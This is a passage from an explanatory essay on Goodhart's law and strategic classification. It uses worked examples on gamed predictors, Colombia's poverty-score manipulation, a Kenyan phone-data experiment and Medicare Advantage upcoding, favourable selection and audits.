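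*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is far broader than the other categories and depends on who acts, whereas the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions. The writer came to accept the category but proposed dividing it further. In one type, rewards are highest in the wrong place. In another, rewards create bad incentives at particular points, as would a tax of 10 per cent on incomes up to $50,000 and 15 per cent on the whole of any larger income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, and would have to earn about $52,900 to keep as much at the higher rate. In a further type, agents find it easier to deceive the regulator than to achieve the goal. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

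If Manheim is right, adversarial Goodhart has no statistical pattern of its own, but it still needs separate treatment because people respond to the rule. Random error in a credit score stays the same when the lender adopts a new formula, but borrowers look for new ways to score well under it. How much they change depends on what they gain and what they must give up to make the change.

### The published rule and the best response

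Strategic classification is a theory of predictors whose subjects weigh this gain against this cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The theory treats the situation as a game:

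1. The school publishes a rule f, which gives each set of features a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. A family with features x knows the rule and picks the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. This choice is the family's best response.
3. The school's payoff is the share of applicants whom it classifies correctly, judged by their original features.

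Moving from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a family changes its features only if this costs less than 2.

Suppose the children who will do well at a school are those with at least 60 books at home. Acceptance is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs 0.1, so a family will buy up to 19 books to get in, but not 20, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth. If the school requires 60 books, families with 41 to 59 buy enough to be accepted. If it requires 79, a family with 60 books buys 19 more and gets in, while a family with 59 would need 20 and doesn't buy them. The school then classifies everyone correctly. Hardt and colleagues use the term "strategic maximum" for the best accuracy any rule can reach after people respond to it.

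This accuracy burdens qualified families, since those with 60 to 78 books have to buy more that they don't need. If a book costs poorer families 0.2 in the same units, they will buy at most nine, and the school will reject qualified children from poor homes with 60 to 69 books. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) cite several papers on the social burden of such cautious rules in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

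The school doesn't have to know beforehand what distinguishes the qualified pupils. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that learns from labelled examples and comes as close as desired to the strategic maximum. It requires the school to know the cost function, which must be separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Books fit this form because the cost is the price of the new collection minus the price of the old one. For cost functions in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed, for instance, that a spammer loses money by removing a link from a message. Their classifier beat a standard one even with little gaming and with errors in the assumed costs.

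Many lenders keep their formulas secret so that applicants can't game them. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because formulas leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's approvals for several months. Once he had worked out the pattern, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

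### Equal and unequal responses

Many scores are weighted sums of features, and people can change a feature by any amount instead of just crossing a line. If a feature has weight w, raising it by a adds wa to the score. Let the cost of doing so be (c/2)a², so that each further step costs more than the one before. The person gains

wa − (c/2)a²,

which is largest when the benefit of one more step, w, equals its cost, ca. The best response is therefore a = w/c, and the score rises by w × w/c = w²/c. Doubling the weight quadruples the shift in the score.

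If the weight is 2, someone with c = 4 raises the feature by 0.5 and the score by 1. Someone with c = 1, who finds the change easier, raises the feature by 2 and the score by 4.

If everyone had c = 4, every score would be too high by 1, and subtracting 1 would make the predictions as good as before. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find that in lending, too, when all borrowers inflate a feature by the same amount, lowering the constant in the formula fully restores its predictive power. In one version of their model, where each borrower either inflates the feature by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, the lender may even do best to raise the weight on the feature until every borrower inflates it.

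Now suppose half the population has c = 4 and the other half has c = 1. The average shift is 2.5, and subtracting it leaves scores 1.5 too low in the first half and 1.5 too high in the second. Suppose that without gaming, a person with c = 4 would score 12 and a person with c = 1 would score 10. Gaming raises their scores to 13 and 14, and the correction lowers them to 10.5 and 11.5, so the wrong person ranks first. Subtracting a different constant can't fix the ranking, because it changes both scores equally.

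Gaming the score also leaves both people worse off than if nobody did it. After the correction, the person with c = 1 has gained 1.5 points through effort worth 2 points, and the person with c = 4 has lost 1.5 points despite effort worth 0.5. But either would do even worse by stopping alone. The person with c = 4, for example, would save the 0.5 and lose another point.

A lower weight reduces the damage. Suppose the outcome is exactly twice the original feature, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and manipulation costs are unrelated to it. If the lender always subtracts the average shift, the mean squared error is

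(2 − w)² + (9/64)w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight. The second comes from unequal gaming. The two halves of the population shift their scores by w²/4 and w², so each shift is 3w²/8 from the average shift, and squaring this gives 9w⁴/64.

| Weight | Error if nobody responds | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (best on the old records) | 0 | 2.25 |
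| 1.51 (where retraining settles) | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 1.33 (best once people respond) | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Retraining starts from 2, goes to 1.28 and then 1.63, and settles at about 1.51. In performative prediction, 1.51 is called stable and 1.33 optimal. Retraining does not reach 1.33 because it does not account for how a lower weight would also reduce gaming. A developer who compared the two weights on records from before anyone responded would prefer 1.51 to 1.33, and 2 to both.

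Retraining may also fail to settle, as it did with the navigation forecast. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a formula with three features and a population in which half the people found manipulation ten times easier than the rest. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining then alternated between a formula with an error of about 1,500 and one with an error of about 4,200. A formula that anticipated people's responses had an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 in use.

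Even if everyone faces the same costs, some people may manipulate their features more than others because they have more to gain. In Gamba and Hennesy's model, the interest rate depends on the estimated chance of repayment, p. If a lender recovers nothing after a default and could earn no interest elsewhere, it breaks even at a rate of 1/p − 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the rate from 100 to 67 per cent, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it only from 25 to 11 per cent. Weaker borrowers therefore manipulate more, which brings their scores closer to those of stronger borrowers.

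Unequal gaming can sometimes improve a prediction. In the example with a weight of 2, people with c = 1 gain 3 points more than the others. If their outcomes were also 3 points higher than those of other people with the same original feature, the extra points would be accurate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, compares this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a difficult action reveals a hidden quality because the action is easier for people who have that quality.

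### Telling gaming from improvement

The calculations so far assume that people's outcomes stay the same when they change their features. Hardt and colleagues build this assumption into their game by judging applicants on their original features. If parents bought books and their children read them, the change would still count as gaming.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which are programs that anyone may help to write. Applicants who learn this contribute more. If skilled programmers contribute a lot but contributing teaches them nothing, the extra contributions raise the score and leave skill unchanged. If contributing does teach programming, skill rises too. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f encourages as

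I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say that it encourages gaming.

The company's records might look the same in both cases, since skill and contributions are correlated either way. Neither a more accurate predictor nor common sense would reliably distinguish the two cases. Rewarding punctuality at work, for example, sounds as if it should raise productivity, but Miller and colleagues cite a study in which it did not.

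A tempting shortcut is to score people only on features that cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement without doing so. Suppose that practice raises skill, that skill leads to contributions, and that the company scores contributions alone. Applicants can practise, pad their record of contributions, or do both. What happens to skill depends on how the costs of the two activities interact:

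- If practising makes contributions cheaper, applicants do more of both. With one set of costs in the model, contributions rise by 2 and both practice and skill rise by 1.
- If the costs are unrelated, applicants only pad their record, and skill stays the same.
- If padding the record makes practice costlier, for example by using up time, applicants practise less and skill falls.

The company therefore has to know what causes skill and also what each activity costs applicants.

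Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a method, given past data and how hard each feature is for people to change, could always find a rule that encourages improvement if one exists. In a version of the hiring example where applicants can change only their contributions, the method would find a rule exactly when contributing causes skill. Repeating this for other features would reveal which of them cause which. Past data alone generally can't reveal that, so the method would need causal knowledge from another source.

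*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods that rely on assumptions to make the causal problem solvable. Some use experiments run while the predictor is in use, and others infer causes by using published rules as a source of variation. Both kinds apply only to regression, where the outcome is a quantity rather than a category.

Miller and colleagues define gaming from the decision-maker's point of view, so the distinction is also not a moral one. They cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule classifies them. Gaming doesn't require a false statement either. The insurer that searched charts for mild heart disease recorded only true diagnoses, whereas upcoding records more than the patient's condition supports.

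### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia's government began using a score to direct social spending to the poor. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a formula turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and the household into a number from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) traces how local officials manipulated this system. The working paper of the same title (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analyses records of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40 per cent of the population, from 1994 to 2003.

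The manipulation changed as people learned the rule. At first many families thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew in later years.

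Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month who had given almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people whose answers were similar enough to be highly suspicious. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people came from different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk appeared on every record.

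Such cases suggest that officials, more than families, were changing the data. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most results matched the recorded scores. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore usually changed the answers rather than the final number, so checking the arithmetic would have caught little of the manipulation.

Local politicians could expect votes from people who got into the programme. Where mayoral elections were one standard deviation more competitive, the cliff was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Weaker evidence suggests that it was smaller where newspapers and community organisations could monitor officials. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this manipulation as adversarial misalignment, not a cobra effect, because the government had not paid anyone to lower scores.

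Worsening poverty or better targeting of poor families could also have lowered scores, but neither would produce a sharp drop in the distribution at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and those scores had a smooth distribution. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed fairly constant. It is harder to tell how much releasing the formula contributed, because in the same years families were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview.

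The best-response model predicts the crowding just below 47 if each further change takes effort. The 45,000 scores of 31 don't fit that prediction, since a smaller change would have been enough. But an official who copies a ready-made set of answers into thousands of records can enter a score of 31 as easily as one of 47. A developer who estimated how hard manipulation is from what families can do would have missed this. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the Colombian study, report that the manipulation corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

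### Phone use in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues compared two formulas in a field experiment, a comparison that the Colombian records do not allow. They knew of no earlier test of a manipulation-resistant predictor on people who were really trying to manipulate it. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to score applicants. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to the app's estimate of a personal characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

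The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
- In other weeks, the researchers rewarded one behaviour chosen at random, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses they estimated the cost c of changing each behaviour.
- In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like, say, a person with a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the formula that set the payment and whether participants could see it.

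An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise. An extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number called by only about 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and this kind of inequality damages a ranking.

One formula came from LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops the less useful features. The other, called strategy-robust, used the estimated costs to anticipate how people would respond. For income, the standard formula took off 0.395 shillings for each text sent and added 0.625 for each call made. The robust formula cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 but still added 0.542 for calls, which are harder to manipulate. The estimated cost for texts was 0.035, so by the rule w²/c a typical person could gain about 4.5 shillings by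 sending fewer texts under the standard formula, but only 0.3 under the robust one.

The researchers measured the gap between what they paid people and what they would have paid if they had known each person's true characteristics. The figures below are root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared gap) in dollars, across all the characteristics.

| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
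|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust formula was slightly worse than the standard one when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. When participants could see the formula, the robust formula's error was 11 per cent lower, a difference chance alone would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

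Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that error rises by only 9.3 per cent if a policymaker switches from a hidden standard formula to a robust one that people can see. The robust formula's own error is 11 per cent higher when it is shown than when it is hidden.

Participants needed to see the formula to game the score effectively. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a formula that offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could try out different amounts using sliders on a screen. With this help, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 38 per cent when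 people knew only that the app was looking for high earners.

The model of people's responses was better at ranking the formulas than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard formula when it was shown to people, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust formula, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A developer who relied on the model would have chosen the right formula but greatly overestimated the benefit of switching.

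The conditions were also simpler than in real lending. Each formula used at most three features, and phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income or intelligence. The researchers capped payments at 1,000 shillings a week, so nobody had as much to gain as the man with 30 SIM cards.

In addition, every response in the experiment was gaming, because sending fewer texts doesn't change a person's income or intelligence. According to the 2020 version of the paper, the model leaves out features that cause the outcome, such as studying, which raises both a test score and the knowledge it measures. Lenders have to deal with such features. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named the hope of a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. If the savings later help them repay, the lender's formula has made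 them safer borrowers, and a correction that treated their saving as manipulation would underrate them.

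## Insurers and the diagnoses that set their payments

The phone users in Nairobi changed their habits to raise their own payments. In Medicare Advantage, the score describes the member, but the insurer submits the diagnoses and receives the money. The private plans covered 34.9 million people in 2025, or 55 per cent of those eligible, according to MedPAC, so even small errors in the payment formula are expensive.

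### From a diagnosis to a payment

Medicare pays the insurer a base rate for each member, multiplied by the member's risk score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, calculates the score by adding a value for demographics, such as age and sex, to a value for each recorded condition. Each condition in the formula is a group of related diagnosis codes with similar treatment costs. If a member has two stages of kidney disease on record, only the more severe one counts. CMS uses diagnoses from one year to set the payment for the next.

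MedPAC gives an example of a member who is an 80-year-old man not eligible for Medicaid, using the 2022 amounts converted into dollars at average spending.

| Conditions on record | Calculation | Payment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $6,726 + $1,284 | $8,010 |
| Diabetes and vascular disease | $6,726 + $1,284 + $3,620 | $11,630 |

The second diagnosis raises the payment by 45 per cent, even if the insurer spends nothing on treating it. Across the 20 most common conditions, one more diagnosis adds an average of about $3,400 a year to the payment.

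CMS fits these amounts to records from traditional Medicare, which mostly pays doctors by the procedure, so doctors gain little from recording every diagnosis. MedPAC points out that the missing diagnoses inflate what the formula pays insurers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men have a disease that adds $3,000 a year to their costs, but doctors record it for only 100 of them. The formula spreads the cost of the other 100 over all 900 men without a recorded diagnosis, or $333 each. It therefore pays $333 for every man and a further $2,667 for each recorded diagnosis, which adds up to the correct total of $600,000. An insurer that covers the same men and records all 200 cases receives about $867,000. That is 44 per cent more than the disease costs, even though every diagnosis is true and the formula correctly predicts spending in traditional Medicare.

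Competition makes it hard for an insurer to avoid recording more diagnoses. An insurer that bids below a benchmark, the most that Medicare will pay, receives part of the difference as a rebate and spends most of it on extra benefits that attract members. In another of MedPAC's examples, two insurers each bid $900 a month to cover the same people. One has an average risk score of 0.97 and receives a rebate of $15 per member. The other records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. A third insurer, with a score of 0.97 and the highest quality rating, receives only $49.

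### How insurers find more diagnoses

In a chart review, an insurer searches its members' medical records for conditions missing from the data it has already submitted. Some insurers and contractors use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in revenue, so one predictor is used to find features that will raise the output of another. Chart reviews identified 33.2 million conditions among 12 million members in 2022, and 9 million of those conditions had no other source. MedPAC estimates that such diagnoses brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023. KFF finds that chart reviews raise the payment for one member in six.

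The second channel is the health risk assessment, a general review of a member's health that sometimes relies on what the member reports. KFF finds that insurers often reward members for completing one. In 2022, 5.7 million conditions appeared on an assessment but in no record of treatment that year, and insurers received about $15 billion for them. Only a fifth of this money came from home visits, and the rest came from assessments at routine check-ups. MedPAC's combined figure for chart reviews and assessments is $34 billion, about half of the total effect of more intensive coding. The combined figure is probably less than the sum of the separate figures because some diagnoses count in both.

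Insurers also pass the incentive on to doctors by paying them for each diagnosis they confirm or giving them a share of the plan's revenue. MedPAC cites a working paper on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. Two years after the doctors joined, their private-plan patients had risk scores 25 per cent higher, with no matching rise in the patients' use of care or in scores based on their prescriptions.

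The extra diagnoses seem to come mainly from differences in recording rather than in members' health. In one study that MedPAC cites, insurers reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare did, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 per cent more often. Another study, which used laboratory data and medical records, found that neither obesity nor chronic kidney disease was more common among members of private plans, although diabetes was. The gap could mean that insurers record too many cases, that traditional Medicare records too few, or both.

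Upcoding is a form of adversarial Goodhart. The government wants the score to reflect expected cost, but insurers want revenue, so they add diagnoses that raise the score without a matching rise in cost. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a normal cobra effect, because the government pays for diagnoses and insurers produce more of them.

### Members who cost less than their scores predict

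Insurers can also be overpaid without changing any records. People with the same risk score differ widely in cost, and favourable selection occurs when those who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans.

Suppose 200 people have a score that predicts $10,000 of spending. Half cost $8,000 because they rarely see a doctor, and half cost $12,000, so the prediction is right on average. If 75 of the cheaper people and 25 of the costlier ones join a private plan, the plan receives $10,000 for each member, but they cost $9,000 on average. The people left in traditional Medicare now cost $11,000 on average. When the government refits the formula to them, it pays the plan $11,000 for members who cost $9,000. Accuracy tests in traditional Medicare would not reveal the overpayment, because the formula is correct on average for the people who stayed.

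The real overpayment has not grown in this way. MedPAC estimates that selection raised payments by 9 to 11 per cent in every year from 2015 to 2023, while the private plans' share of eligible people rose from 32 to 52 per cent. As more people joined the private plans, the average cost of people with a given score probably rose in both programmes.

Favourable selection exploits errors already in the formula. An insurer that designs its benefits to attract cheaper members causes what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, because it selects people without changing them. But some of the selection may happen without any strategy by the insurer, because people who seldom use care may mind less that a private plan limits their choice of doctors.

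### Separating coding from health

Higher scores in private plans could reflect more intensive coding or sicker members. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton used county-level data to separate the two in *Upcoding* (2020). A move from traditional Medicare to a private plan does not change the overall health of a county's Medicare population. Suppose that population's average score would be 1 under traditional coding, and private plans add 0.06 to every member's score. If the plans' share of the population rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the county's average rises from 1.012 to 1.024, whether the people who moved were healthy or ill.

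According to MedPAC's summary, Geruso and Layton found that scores rose about 6 per cent faster in the first year after people joined a private plan than in traditional Medicare, and about 2 per cent faster in the second. The design assumes that a county's health doesn't change for other reasons in step with the growth of private plans.

MedPAC compares the scores of people in the two programmes who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution, and attributes any difference to coding. To estimate selection, it compares the earlier spending of people who switched from traditional Medicare with what their scores predicted. It then projects how this gap changes over time and extends the result to other members.

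In its March 2026 report, MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, $76 billion more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Compared with traditional Medicare | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +11% | +57 |
| Coding, after CMS's adjustment | +4% | +22 |
| Everything else | −1% | −3 |
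| Total | +14% | +76 |

KFF's figure of $28 billion for coding matches MedPAC's estimate for 2025, when the total was also $76 billion. Selection now costs more than twice as much as coding, although upcoding is the more obvious abuse.

MedPAC checks its total against the insurers' own bids. If selection and coding had no effect, the bids would imply that private plans spend 28 per cent less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. Allowing for both effects reduces the saving to 18 per cent, which is closer to the 12 to 16 per cent found in three recent studies. The comparison supports a large combined effect but cannot show how much of it comes from coding.

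Insurers dispute assumptions behind both estimates. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), who work for the insurer Humana, object in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* that people who switched from traditional Medicare make up only about a third of private-plan members and may have different cost patterns from the rest. The worry is reasonable, but MedPAC cites two studies of people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible, and both found even more favourable selection.

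The coding estimate would be too high if private-plan members were sicker than other people of the same age and sex. Studies with other designs support MedPAC here too. Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, allowed for differences in health between the people who join each plan. MedPAC says their estimate for 2014 and two others for later years were all slightly higher than its own.

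### The smaller estimate from CMS

In January 2026, Albanese, Aramanda and colleagues, including Chris Klomp, the CMS official in charge of Medicare, published a much smaller estimate of the coding gap. They applied version 28 (V28), a revised payment formula that CMS began to phase in only in 2024, to data from 2022. The new formula roughly halved the gap, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026). After CMS's standard adjustment, 1.5 to 2 percentage points remained.

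The industry presented the CMS analysis as refuting MedPAC. In *MedPAC*, a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, Buck (2026) wrote that coding intensity was "in reality much smaller" than MedPAC's figures. *7 Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) contrasted a gap of roughly 2 per cent for 2022 with MedPAC's 10 per cent. But MedPAC's figure is for what insurers received under the formula then in force, while the CMS analysis estimates what they would have received under a formula not yet in effect.

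| Estimate | Year of the scores | Formula | Gap left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022 | Old | About 10% |
| CMS analysis | 2022 | V28 | 1.5 to 2 points |
| MedPAC | 2024 | V28 | About 3% |
| MedPAC's projection | 2026 | V28 | About 4% |

The 2024 figure follows from MedPAC's estimate that V28 scores would have been about 9 per cent too high that year before the adjustment. Using the same formula removes most of the disagreement. The rest is consistent with a gradual rise in coding after 2022.

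Adler and colleagues note that the CMS analysis assumes insurers do not change their behaviour, and so probably overstates how much the new formula will achieve. The 2022 records reflect how insurers coded under the old formula, so, like the phone data from the control weeks in Nairobi, they cannot show how anyone would respond to a formula not yet in use.

MedPAC's projection is also uncertain. It assumes coding keeps growing by 0.7 percentage points a year, the recent rate under the old formula, and doesn't model how insurers will respond to the new one. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected that scores in 2025 would be 16 per cent too high before the adjustment. It has since lowered this to 12 per cent, partly because V28 reduced the gap more than MedPAC had expected.

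### A flat cut and a revised formula

Since 2010 the law has required CMS to reduce all private-plan scores to offset differences in coding. The cut was 3.41 per cent at first and has been about 5.9 per cent since 2018. CMS may cut scores by more than the legal minimum but never has. In 2025 the insurers' trade association, AHIP, quoted CMS's view that the minimum was "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns" (*CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare*). MedPAC calculates that offsetting the average effect of these differences in 2026 would take a cut of 9.3 per cent.

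A flat cut works well only if all insurers inflate their scores equally, as with borrowers who all inflate a feature by the same amount. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, scores ranged from about 8 per cent below those of similar people in traditional Medicare to about 20 per cent above. About 16 per cent of members were with insurers that coded less than the cut assumed, so it penalised those insurers for others' inflation. The cut also leaves the incentive to inflate almost intact, since taking 5.9 per cent off a diagnosis worth $3,620 removes only $214.

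V28, which CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026, changed how much individual diagnoses add to an insurer's payment. It removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes, according to Adler and colleagues. It dropped angina, which the most intensive fifth of private-plan contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also gave the three categories of diabetes the same value, so an insurer no longer gains by recording complications of the disease.

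This reform targeted insurers with high coding better than the flat cut did. In 2024, V28 lowered scores by an average of 11.5 percentage points for organisations that had coded 20 to 25 per cent above traditional Medicare under the old formula, but by 1.6 points for those that had coded slightly below it. The effect still varied between insurers that had coded at similar levels. Of three organisations that had been 14.5 to 14.9 per cent above traditional Medicare, one was still 11.8 per cent above it under V28, another 8.6 per cent and the third 0.5 per cent.

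However, giving related conditions the same value can make selection more profitable. Suppose diabetes without complications adds $1,000 to a member's costs, diabetes with complications adds $3,000, and the two are equally common. A single payment of $2,000 removes the reward for exaggerating complications. But the insurer now gains $1,000 on each diabetic member without complications and loses $1,000 on each one with them, so it has a reason to attract those without complications.

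Despite the lower scores, the rebates that pay for members' extra benefits reached a record average of $222 a month in 2026 because insurers lowered their bids.

On 6 April 2026, CMS set the rules for 2027 in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). The rules exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews (those the insurer does not tie to the record of a particular visit), unless the member has switched insurers. They also exclude diagnoses from audio-only appointments. CMS left the coding adjustment at 5.9 per cent and kept the formula introduced in 2024 instead of adopting a newer calibration.

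An insurer may be able to get an excluded diagnosis back into the data, for example by linking the review to a visit. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* lists such recapture among the factors that will determine whether the change is worth its compliance costs. Brookings reads CMS's projections as showing that the package proposed in January would have narrowed the coding gap by 2.4 percentage points, less than the 4-point gap that MedPAC estimates for 2026. MedPAC would go further and has long recommended that CMS ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments, use two years of records so that fewer chronic conditions go unrecorded in traditional Medicare, and then adjust for the remaining differences. One version of the adjustment would make larger cuts for insurers that code more.

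### What audits have found

CMS also audits insurers after paying them, to check whether medical records support the diagnoses. These audits don't measure coding intensity, because a true diagnosis found by chart review passes even if traditional Medicare would never have recorded it.

The health department's inspector general, who runs similar audits, found that medical records did not support 70 per cent of the diagnosis codes examined in at least 30 contracts. The audits targeted, among other diagnoses, acute strokes recorded at a doctor's visit with no matching hospital record, and 96 per cent of these were wrong. In most such cases the patient had probably had a stroke in the past, which does not raise the payment. The inspector general chose diagnoses that were likely to be wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to the overall error rate.

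Audits have recovered little money. For 2007, CMS examined 37 contracts and found that most had overpayment rates well above 10 per cent, but it recovered only $13.7 million because it reclaimed payments only for the 7,437 members in its samples. For years up to 2017, it audited about 5 per cent of contracts a year and sampled 201 members in each. An insurer with a contract of 50,000 members could therefore expect to repay less than a dollar for an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,400. If CMS could apply the sample's error rate to the whole contract, the expected repayment would be about $170. If it also audited every contract, the insurer could expect to repay the full $3,400.

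In 2023, CMS adopted a rule that let it extrapolate in this way for payments from 2018 onwards. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract, and it selected 355 contracts for the 2019 payment year. But Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule because of how CMS had adopted it. When MedPAC reported in March 2026, CMS had filed notice of an appeal, and it was still unclear how much money the audits could recover.

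Several lawsuits against insurers, including UnitedHealth and Anthem, allege that they used chart reviews to add diagnoses but not to check those they had already submitted. Some also allege that an insurer knew its diagnoses lacked support. MedPAC reports these claims as allegations, and neither the audits nor the estimates of coding intensity establish what an insurer knew.

### Ranking insurers by their tendency to game

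An auditor with limited staff needs to know which insurers to examine first. The obvious choice is those that report the most illness, but they may simply have the sickest members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who’s Gaming the System?*, adapt strategic classification to this problem. In their model, an insurer whose members have a condition at a true rate d* reports the rate d that maximises

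R(d) − λ c(d − d*),

where R is the reward for reporting, c is the cost of exaggeration and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. All insurers share R and c but differ in λ. In the paper's example, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, so the best choice is d = d* + 1/(2λ).

| Insurer | True rate | λ | Reported rate | Rate it would report for A's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 | 10% | 10% |
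| B | 12% | 30 | 13.7% | 6.7% |

Insurer B reports more illness, but insurer A exaggerates three times as much. The auditor cannot calculate λ from the reported rate, because a high rate could come from exaggeration or from illness. Chang and colleagues prove that the auditor can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would have reported for the same members. The one that would have reported the higher rate is more willing to game. Nobody observes two insurers reporting on the same person, so the method estimates the missing reports from similar people, as in a study of a medical treatment.

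In simulations with 20 insurers whose members differed greatly in health, seven audits guided by the best version of the method caught an average of 86 per cent of the five worst offenders. A standard method for detecting outliers caught 52 per cent. Ranking insurers by how much illness they reported was worse than choosing at random. When the insurers' members were alike, the version that caught 86 per cent did no better than outlier detection, but other versions still outperformed it.

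The test on real data was much weaker, and it studied providers in traditional Medicare, not insurers. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how often these providers diagnosed diabetes, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, but the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036). In 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five results with p < 0.05 on average.

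*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, ranked 427 real private-plan contracts. It used data on 128,455 people who had moved from traditional Medicare to private plans in 2019, so their earlier diagnoses came from records no private plan had influenced. It compared contracts only within the same local market, adjusted for each person's earlier risk score and combined the local comparisons into a national ranking.

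Members of higher-ranked contracts were less likely to receive treatment for the conditions on their records. For chronic lung disease, the treatment rate differed by about 1 percentage point between adjacent tenths of the ranking. In a simulation where misreporting averaged 10 per cent and varied widely between contracts, auditing the top tenth of a moderately inaccurate ranking caught 84 per cent of the misreporting. The same audit caught less than 20 per cent when misreporting averaged 30 per cent and varied little between contracts.

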